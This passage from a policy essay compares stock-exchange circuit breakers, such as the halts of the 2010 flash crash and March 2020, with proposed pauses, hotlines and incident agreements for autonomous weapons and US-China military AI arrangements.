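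People can be predictable too. In June 1982 Israel flew decoy drones towards Syrian air-defence batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. The crews revealed their positions by switching on their radars and firing, and Israeli aircraft then attacked them. A tricked crew may behave differently the next day, but software repeats the response until somebody changes it. The directive therefore requires proof that engineers can reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

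An enemy may also want the weapon to fire. In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it was preventing foreign manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". He also asked whether adversaries might use such incidents to turn allied countries against hosting American forces. The enemy would then gain from the mistake even if it destroyed nothing itself.

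Armed forces can keep their thresholds secret or vary them at random to make them harder to exploit, although an enemy can still probe with cheap drones and watch what happens. Secrecy also has a drawback in a crisis, because a rival can't be reassured by a limit it doesn't know about.

### When a rule can do the job

On the night of 24 October 1944, the American submarine USS Tang fired a torpedo that circled back and sank it, killing most of the crew. Later American torpedoes carried a device that shut down the motor if a gyroscope showed that the torpedo had turned back towards the submarine. This rule meets the three requirements for a programmed fail-safe. Designers had foreseen the fault, though only because earlier torpedoes had circled. The trigger did not depend on the sonar that guided the torpedo to its target. Shutting down the motor also put the torpedo in a safe state, because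 it then sank.

Many of the rules in the table lack at least one of these requirements. A target-type limit usually relies on the same sensors that caused the mistake. Pausing a gun during a missile attack does not put it in a safe state. Foresight is the hardest requirement, since, as Scharre wrote in Defense One, "testers can only harden a system against known risks". The Pentagon's directive calls for analysis of unanticipated behaviour during testing. But adversaries won't share their software for a trial, and Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody can test in advance how two hostile swarms will interact.

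The best defence of fixed rules is that panic and fatigue don't affect them. Altmann and Sauer, who favour a ban on autonomous weapons, report the argument that machines feel neither fear nor stress and could delay returning fire because they have no instinct for self-preservation. The Vincennes case strongly supports this view. The ship's data correctly showed an aircraft climbing, but frightened crew members believed it was descending. A rule that blocked fire at any climbing aircraft in a civilian air corridor would have saved the 290 people aboard. Such a rule would also be as reliable in the twenty-third hour of a Patriot crew's watch as in the first.

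But applying a rule steadily helps only if the rule fits the case. An Iranian fighter pilot who knew about a ban on firing at climbing aircraft could have approached in a climb. It is also much easier to hold fire when the target under attack is an empty drone than when it is a ship with 200 people aboard, whether people or software control the guns. And the people who write the rules can be frightened too. A government that expects a surprise attack may choose a high multiple for its replies, and the software will apply it as written.

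Rules are therefore safer as vetoes than as triggers. A mistaken veto can be disastrous if it blocks a justified shot and a ship is hit as a result, but a mistaken trigger starts an attack that nobody ordered, and the victim may retaliate. The bomber procedure could only send aircraft home, whereas Perimeter's conditions could lead to the launch of thousands of warheads.

An automatic pause works best if both sides stop, because then neither is exposed while the other keeps firing. But a navy can program a pause only into its own guns. Altmann and Sauer also point out that nobody can impose a pause on both sides the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone.

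## How stock exchanges halt a runaway market

An exchange can halt everyone because its computers match every buyer with a seller. When they stop matching, a trader who wants to carry on has nobody to trade with. A halt of this kind seems to have worked during the crash of 6 May 2010, from which Scharre took the idea of a human circuit breaker. Many traders also paused separately that afternoon, which made the crash worse.

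### The crash of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, investigated the crash. Their joint report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, traced it largely to one big sale on a day when prices were already falling. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes a long summary.

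The trouble began in Chicago with the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors had been worrying about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. An earlier sale of the same size, done partly by hand, had taken the company more than five hours. The program finished in about twenty minutes.

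High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold much for long, so they soon began selling, often to each other. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If the fast traders then resold the same contracts to each other until volume reached 30,000, the program would sell 2,700, although no new buyer had appeared.

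The price fell about 3 per cent in the four minutes after 2:41. In the next 15 seconds, fast traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent, and offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes the safeguard behind the pause. Many traders leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can set off the next. If a chain of stop orders would move the price by more than a set limit, in this case six index points (about half of one per cent), the computers stop matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders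 during the pause, and trading restarts with an auction, as it does every morning.

Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed and then began to climb. The fund's program had not changed. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 over the next six minutes while prices were rising. The pause therefore worked by giving buyers time to arrive, not by stopping the seller, though some buyers might have come anyway. Five seconds is far too short for a person to find out why a market is collapsing, so this was a success for a pre-programmed rule more than for human judgement.

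Trading in the shares themselves went differently. At about 2:45, automatic pauses stopped many of the systems run by market makers, the firms that offer to buy and sell shares all day, so that staff could check what was happening. The staff reasonably wondered whether the prices were data errors, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many decided to stay out of the market. With so few real buyers left, an order to sell at any price could meet a "stub quote", an offer of perhaps a penny that a firm posts only because a rule requires it to always quote a price. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for $100,000.

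Most firms had checked their data by about 3 p.m., and most prices recovered. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made since 2:40 at a price at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price. This covered more than 20,000 trades, but not sales at half price, which stood.

Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every account's E-Mini trades, found that the fast trading programs usually blamed for the crash bought and sold in the same pattern during it as on the previous three days. The fast traders and the slower traders who did similar work never held more than 6,000 net contracts combined, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. If the programs were operating normally, someone inspecting each one beforehand might have found nothing wrong.

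Retellings of the crash also tend to exaggerate its speed. *Preventing a flash war*, an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that applies the case to military AI, says the Dow Jones index fell by over 9 per cent in five minutes. According to the regulators, the main indices had already lost over 4 per cent before the plunge, then fell another 5 to 6 per cent during it. The market-wide circuit breaker of the time required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, so it was never triggered.

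### The present American rules

In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The pause could begin only after the price had moved that far. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a band around the recent price.

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how computers average a share's price over the previous five minutes and set limits above and below it. For most large companies the limits are 5 per cent away, so a share averaging $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75 and nobody accepts or withdraws it within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Because the limits move with the average, they can slow a long fall but cannot prevent one.

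Shares reached the 15-second stage 97,195 times in 2025. In roughly eight cases out of nine, traders cleared the problem within the 15 seconds. The other cases led to 10,763 pauses, or about 43 per trading day. There were 8,787 pauses in 2024.

Separate rules halt the whole market when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close.

| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Single-share band | Usually 5% from the recent average for large companies, 10% for smaller ones, 20% for shares between $0.75 and $3 | Blocks trades outside the band; five-minute pause if the price stays at the limit |
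| Market-wide, Level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% before 3:25 p.m. | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide, Level 2 | S&P 500 down 13% before 3:25 p.m. | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide, Level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% at any time in the trading day | Market closes for the day |

These thresholds date from 2012, and the exchanges still test the halts. In *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026), NYSE Regulation reminded firms of a test on 11 April and of the rule that certain firms must take part in at least one test a year.

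The main change in 2026 is a set of price limits for night trading, because some exchanges plan to trade 23 hours a day. On 5 August, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved price bands of 20 per cent for most shares between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., which the exchanges expect to introduce on 6 December. Trading in a share that reaches its limit at night will not pause automatically, but the exchange that lists the share may halt trading in it until the night session ends. Fewer people trade at night, so a short pause would be less likely to attract buyers.

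Bands and halts may be about equally good at slowing a fall. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) describes a simulated market in which both had much the same effect when their price limits and timing matched, but bands did worse when the time range used to set them was too short. The researchers caution that this finding in favor of halts should be applied only to rules on individual shares and to falls caused by mistaken orders.

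### Pauses that spread trouble

On 24 August 2015 fears about the Chinese economy sent the Dow down more than 1,000 points within minutes of the opening. The S&P 500 never reached the 7 per cent threshold, so the market stayed open. But the single-share bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities that day, according to SEC staff.

Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which own a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many of the shares in the baskets had paused or not yet opened, so the traders could not be sure what a basket was worth or easily trade it. Some funds fell by more than a third, far more than the shares they owned. Each pause followed its rule, but together the pauses removed information that people needed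 to price everything else. The exchanges later changed how they set the first band of the day and how they reopen a share after a pause.

China's breaker, which took effect on 4 January 2016, failed even faster. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if the index fell 7 per cent. The index reached both levels on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5 per cent in the first 15 minutes, and when trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent in about two minutes. The regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

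The two thresholds were very close together. After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew that a further fall of two points would shut the market, so they had good reason to sell at once.

### The magnet effect

Economists use the term "magnet effect" when the threshold for a trading halt seems to pull the price towards it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor has to sell some shares today to repay a loan, and that failing to sell would cost her 2 per cent of their value. While the index is well above the threshold, the chance of a halt in the next ten minutes may be one in twenty. Waiting then costs her 0.1 per cent on average, so she can afford to hold out for a better price. When the index is one point above the threshold, the chance may be one in two. Waiting now costs 1 per cent on average, so she will accept up to 1 per cent less to sell immediately. If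 enough people do the same, the index falls the last point and triggers the halt without any further bad news. An army that knows when a ceasefire will start has a similar reason to seize ground just before it.

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, made an early version of this argument. He also showed that when a halt would cover both a main market and a smaller one, traders may move to the smaller one beforehand and make its prices more volatile.

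*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of a model market, one with a breaker and one without. The breaker lowered prices overall and made them more volatile as they approached the threshold. Sellers had to accept less because buyers risked being stuck with their shares during a halt. The paper also examines E-Mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared a threshold, volatility and trading rose and further falls became more likely, as the model predicted. Markets are usually more volatile when they are falling, even without a breaker, so this pattern alone cannot prove that the breaker caused the volatility. However, volatility rose more steeply close to the threshold, which is harder to explain by falling prices alone.

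Chen does not want to abolish breakers. In his team's model, breakers can leave investors better or worse off, depending on how much of the trading is irrational speculation and how much is people sharing risks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023). Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that Chen advises wider thresholds for volatile markets such as China's, and wants regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on the price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* offers some support for the second suggestion, because a halt triggered by volatility weakened the magnet effect in its model.

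### March 2020

Before the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States, the country's market-wide circuit breaker had halted trading only once, in October 1997. It then did so four times in ten days, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) reconstructs what happened.

On each of the four days, staff at the New York Stock Exchange expected a halt and opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators. When the index had fallen 7 per cent, automatic messages stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. The Chicago exchange did not receive these messages. Its staff heard about the halt on the call and stopped futures trading manually, about a minute late, after roughly 4,400 more contracts had traded. Nobody cancelled those trades, but the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 late trades of their own.

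After each halt, every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the scheduled restart, and quoted prices soon became less volatile. The group concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and caused no harm. Its members came from the exchanges, an industry regulator and six large financial firms, so they were partly judging their own rules.

The index still closed down 7.6 per cent on 9 March 2020, 9.5 per cent on 12 March and 12 per cent on 16 March. These losses do not really count against the circuit breaker, because the alarm was largely justified. A pause could give investors time to think about the pandemic, but many still wanted to sell afterwards. In the crash of 2010, which resembled a false alarm, a short pause let people see that prices had become absurd.

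Researchers disagree about whether the halts had a "magnet effect", drawing prices towards the threshold that triggers them. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), which represents exchanges, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before a halt, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, however, noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that shares became more volatile immediately after reopening, but that trading increased and people bought the shares that had fallen most. Chen told Vereckey that he saw no obvious sign that the market was malfunctioning, and that it would probably have managed without the halts.

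Four halts are too few to settle this, and three of them are poor tests. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, so shareholders had almost no chance to see the halt approaching and rush to sell. On 9 and 12 March it took four to six minutes, after futures had fallen overnight to their own limit. The only slow approach was on 18 March, when the index slid towards the threshold for about two hours. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) calls breakers "ill-understood and understudied", which seems fair given that most large markets use them.

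### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes while the wider market stayed calm. According to the SEC's order, a technician had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight servers and missed the last one. An old program on that server started running when the market opened. It no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made over four million trades in 154 stocks.

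Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. The buying and selling nearly balanced, so the index hardly moved, and a market-wide breaker could not have detected the problem at any threshold. The single-share pauses then in force did not start until 9:45, 15 minutes after the opening, and needed a 10 per cent move within five minutes, so they caught only a few of the affected stocks.

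People at Knight could have caught the error before the market opened, when the firm's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning it, but nobody had designed these as alarms and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, engineers guessed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. The old program then started running on those servers too. Knight had people on the loop for the whole 45 minutes, but they did not know what to switch off.

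The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved furthest, and Knight had to bear almost all the loss. It survived with $400 million from outside investors and merged with a rival the following year.

### The powers behind a halt

Market authorities can do five things that make these halts work, and it is a separate question whether anyone can do them to states.

American stock exchanges can see the whole market because they report their trades to shared data feeds, and a computer checks the fall in the S&P 500 every second. Prices are much easier to see than causes. Regulators took almost five months to publish their full explanation of the 2010 crash, but the pause in Chicago needed only the orders and prices on one exchange. Watching the whole market can also miss a single firm's mistake, such as Knight's, which did not show up in the index.

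Stock exchanges can set a common trigger in advance. Anyone can check whether an index has fallen 7 per cent, and nobody has to agree on who is to blame before trading stops. Choosing the threshold is harder. American regulators have changed the index, the thresholds and the length of the halts over the years, and Chen describes the process as mostly intuition and trial and error.

Stock exchanges can stop everyone from trading at once. The essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law treats this central control as the essence of a circuit breaker, and the events of 2010 support that view. The Chicago exchange's pause kept sellers from trading while buyers gathered, whereas sellers carried on when market makers paused separately. An exchange's halt does not depend on traders being honest or cautious, because an order sent during the halt cannot turn into a trade.

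Exchanges can undo some of the damage by cancelling trades and returning the shares and the money, at least on paper. But when a firm buys during a crash, the exchange may cancel the purchase and let a matching sale stand. Several firms told the regulators that this worry had affected their trading on 6 May 2010. That September, the SEC approved clearer rules about which trades the exchanges would cancel.

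Authorities can also punish people who break the rules. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013 for inadequate controls on its orders. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders he never intended to complete, including on the day of the crash. How much he contributed to it is disputed, and the regulators' 2010 report did not mention him. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and received a year of home detention in 2020, nearly ten years after the crash. Prosecutors could bring him before an American court only because Britain agreed to extradite him.

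## What states have instead of a shared authority

Britain extradited Sarao under a treaty it had chosen to sign, and no higher body could have forced it to. Governments at war have nobody above them either. Johnson thinks this makes a military version of the 2010 crash more dangerous than the original.

### The argument and its missing step

Johnson argues that automated forces may react to each other so quickly that commanders can no longer contain or end the fighting. He compares this with finance, where trading programs amplified the 2010 crash but an authority can impose fail-safes on everyone. He says no authority can do this to states. He concludes that a similar runaway event would be especially alarming where rivals compete hard, attackers have the advantage and few rules apply, as in cyberspace, missile defence and anti-satellite weapons.

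The claim about speed is plausible for missile defence, but no war between two automated forces has tested it yet. The comparison with finance is reasonably good, because the trading halt that seemed to help in 2010 applied to every trader. Whether states lack an authority that can impose a halt on both sides depends on which states are fighting.

Even if all of this is true, it shows only that nobody outside the fight would stop it. Johnson's conclusion also requires that the two sides could not stop it themselves, which he does not argue. His own remedy suggests that they could do something, since he wants the United States and China to coordinate confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that make rival forces easier to understand and keep governments talking) and to agree on a framework of rules for military AI.

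### War and the five powers of an exchange

A financial exchange receives every order before it becomes a trade, but in a fight between two warships, each crew sees only its own radar picture and has to guess what the other sees. Satellites can show outsiders where the ships are, but not what rules their software follows. Even well-informed outsiders may be unable to act. In 2017, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe counted about 400,000 ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine but could only report them.

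Rival armed forces also have no common trigger like a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence after an armed attack, but both sides in a war usually claim that the other attacked first. A simpler trigger, such as ten missiles within a minute, would avoid the question of blame but would still need a missile count that both sides believed.

The power to stop both sides is the hardest for states to reproduce. A financial exchange can prevent a trade by doing nothing, but a state can launch a missile without the consent of the state it is attacking.

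Governments can undo only part of the harm from an attack. In 1988 the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, and eight years later the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died. Such a payment may ease a dispute, but it cannot reverse an attack the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

Punishment depends heavily on who the offender is. In 2023 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Russian president Vladimir Putin over alleged war crimes in Ukraine. Russia rejects the allegations. In November 2026 Putin met Donald Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where the three pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They also promised talks on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Putin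 said afterwards that the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

### The Security Council and the veto

The UN Security Council comes closest to having an exchange's powers. Under Article 40 of the Charter it can call on the parties to a conflict to take provisional measures, such as a ceasefire, without deciding who is right. This is much like a trading halt. The Council can then impose sanctions on a state that refuses, or authorise other states to use force against it.

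These powers have worked against a country without a powerful protector. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Council demanded its withdrawal the same day. It then imposed sanctions, authorised force and set up a commission that paid victims about $52 billion out of Iraqi oil revenue. But the Iraqi army left Kuwait only after a war, nearly seven months after the invasion.

The Council cannot do this to its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it. A party to a dispute has to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, eleven members voted to order a Russian withdrawal, and Russia vetoed the resolution. Three weeks later the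 International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia continued them.

Johnson's premise therefore doesn't hold for all states, but it does hold for the rivals he worries about most. The United States, China and Russia can each veto action by the UN Security Council, the only body with the legal power to halt a fight between them.

### Who gains from a pause

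A trading halt is roughly neutral between buyers and sellers, and the exchange has no stake in which does better. A ceasefire usually helps one side more. Suppose country A has ten missiles ready to fire, and country B has four, with twelve more on lorries an hour away from its launchers. After a one-minute pause, A still leads by ten to four, but after two hours, B leads by sixteen to ten. A has good reason to refuse the longer pause, or to fire before it starts.

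This makes the five-second halt in Chicago difficult to copy. A pause that short would not let any lorries arrive, but it would not give ministers time to learn what had happened either. A pause long enough for them to find out and talk would also let the weaker side reload, hide its launchers or bring up troops.

On 22 October 1973, after sixteen days of war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Council adopted a ceasefire resolution that the United States and the Soviet Union had drafted together, and gave the armies twelve hours to comply. Fighting continued after the deadline, with each side blaming the other, and within two days Israeli forces had cut off Egypt's Third Army. Egypt needed the front to freeze, while Israel gained by advancing a little further. In March 2025, when the United States proposed a 30-day ceasefire and Ukraine accepted, Putin's concern was that the pause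 itself could help his opponent. He asked whether Ukraine would use the month to mobilise and rearm.

Before any fighting starts, two governments may find it easier to agree on a pause in a future conflict, because neither knows which side the pause would help. But once they are fighting, the side that is winning can still break its promise.

### Hotlines

Nobody can impose a halt on governments, so they rely mostly on talking to each other. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. The next year the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, a teleprinter link for written messages. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and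 Stability?* (2026).

On 8 June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, USS Liberty, off the Egyptian coast. They killed 34 Americans in what Israel called a case of mistaken identity. The US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship, and the Soviet Union, which was supporting Egypt, might have taken them for an American attack on the country. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate, which Soviet radar could not have shown by tracking their course.

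A modern link delivers a message almost at once, but leaders still need time to find out what happened, agree on what to say and get an answer. Suppose this takes half an hour, and two ships' automated defences each take ten seconds to answer the other's fire. In that time, each ship will have fired ninety times, which is close to the number of launch tubes on an American destroyer. The call would come too late for these two ships, but it could still keep others out of the fight.

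A hotline also helps only if someone is willing to use it. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, it had a direct line to Pakistan's military commanders. Bloomberg reported that India did not use it to tell them about the accident.

China has cut off military contacts to show its displeasure. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims. Beijing then suspended its hotline with the United States, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report. The Chinese foreign ministry's own list of measures named talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two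 defence ministers.

That November the two countries agreed to restore military contacts, but according to UA.News, they made little use of them. Refusing a call is an easy and visible way for a government to signal anger, so governments are most likely to refuse during a dispute, when a call would be most useful.

### Rules for meeting at sea

Two navies can follow rules they have agreed in advance even if nobody answers the telephone. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships regularly harassed each other. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with two Soviet destroyers on successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

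The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Each told its captains to stay clear of the other's formations, to use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other's ships. Pilots had to take care when approaching ships and could not practise attacks on them. The agreement set no minimum distance between ships, so captains still had to use their judgement. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés, and their officers met once a year to review them.

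The agreement had no court and no penalties. It faced a severe test in the 1973 war, when well over a hundred American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean, and neither fleet fired on the other. Both governments also had strong reasons to avoid a battle, so the rules do not fully explain the restraint. Nor did the rules prevent deliberate confrontation. In February 1988 two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed, though again nobody fired.

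Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed something similar for machines in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Their "international autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave when they meet another country's. They also suggested marking such systems and declaring some areas off limits to them.

A dispute in 2016 shows the kind of gap such rules might fill. As Johnson recounts, China seized an American underwater drone that it called a hazard to navigation. The United States called the seizure unlawful and said the drone was a sovereign vessel. China returned the drone after several days of argument. An armed drone with a rule to defend itself might have used force before diplomats could resolve the dispute.

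An agreement could require, for example, that an uncrewed ship stay two kilometres from foreign warships, broadcast a warning before firing in self-defence, and never treat a collision as an attack. Software could apply these rules in a fraction of a second, faster than any hotline. A rival could check compliance with many of them using its own radar and radios, without seeing the code. But the software would need a rule for an odd situation that a captain under the 1972 agreement could recognise and treat as an exception. Navies may also refuse to publish a distance or a warning procedure that an enemy could exploit.

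### The position in November 2026

No government has adopted that proposal as a treaty. The United States and China have begun to set up broader arrangements for AI, but most of these are still promises to talk.

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents. The White House called them "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel was still being built in November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a speech. Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) quotes him as saying each country would use it to notify the other quickly of serious incidents involving its models.

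If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's computers, for example, Washington could use such a channel to explain that nobody had ordered the intrusion. The channel might not cover a clash between two ships' missile defences, which can go wrong without using an advanced model. Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP quotes in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text would define an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel.

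The two militaries have a separate process. At the September summit, their governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Officers and officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for the fourth meeting of their working group, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. The Pentagon's account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), says they agreed that practical communication measures were important and discussed additional channels, but it does not mention a signed memorandum.

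Bessent made a larger claim on 20 November, after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. He told CNBC the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. In the same interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

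If the understanding covers any military decision, a ship's automatic defences might break it every time they fired. If it covers only major operations, those defences are probably exempt, but so is the exchange of fire that might start a war. A human could also count as "involved" merely by switching the system on.

According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, with no mention of military decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

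A narrower and better documented understanding came earlier, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's summary repeated the point, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*. The statement rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it does not restrict AI in the warning systems that alert a president to an incoming attack. War on the Rocks points out that AI in those systems could distort the decision even if a human still makes it.

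Most other states want binding rules on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, held a review conference in Geneva. They gave a group of government experts until late 2028 to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews, a Turkish broadcaster. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

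The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can insist on weaker terms. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding text. The Red Cross committee wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a treaty might prevent some accidents but would not give anyone the power to stop two fleets already firing at each other.

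### Keeping rules without an enforcer

Rules can be useful without an enforcer. War on the Rocks argues that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to stumble into a war because of an AI error, and that rivals who share such an interest can agree on confidence-building measures. Johnson is more doubtful, writing that such efforts would succeed only if all parties had benign intentions. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is good evidence against him. Its two signatories kept it going through the tensions of the early 1980s, even though they had thousands of nuclear warheads ready to use against each other.

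Repeating the earlier game between two rivals shows how this can work. Compared with both countries keeping their human checks, a country that automates alone gains 1, and if both automate, each loses 1. Suppose the rivals now play every year, and a country caught cheating faces an automated rival from the next year onwards.

Let *δ* be the weight that a government gives next year's result compared with this year's, and let *d* be the chance that its rival detects a year of cheating. Cheating gains 1 now. If the rival detects it, the cheat loses 1 in every later year, and all those losses are worth *δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. Cheating therefore does not pay if

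*d* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1.

If *δ* is 0.9, the later losses are worth 9, so a one-in-nine chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If *δ* is 0.6, they are worth 1.5, and the chance must be at least two in three. Below 0.5, even certain detection does not deter cheating. A government that expects war within weeks cares little about next year's result, so an agreement that holds comfortably in peacetime can fail as a crisis gets worse.

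The formula assumes that the rival retaliates forever and that both sides understand what counts as cheating. Governments may forgive a breach or mistake an accident for one. But the history fits the general pattern. War on the Rocks notes that in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. It adds that a departure from agreed behaviour can be an early warning.

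Both governments may want to avoid an accidental war while each hopes the other will hold back more. Trump and Xi can agree that people should stay in control and still order faster weapons, because each fears being the slower side if the understanding fails.

### Checking that a person decides

Rivals that rely on detection have particular trouble verifying human control, because it leaves little for an inspector to count. Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, American inspectors could visit a Russian base and count the warheads on a missile. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* notes that the treaty expired in February 2026. A warhead count would probably still be right a week later, but an army can change its drones' software overnight.

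A weapon's behaviour reveals some cheating. People need about a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and much longer to judge a target. So if a gun fires at a new threat within a tenth of a second, no human approved that shot. If a drone finds a new target after losing its radio link, no human approved that target either. A slow response is much weaker evidence that a human was involved, because programmers can make a machine wait ten seconds before firing.

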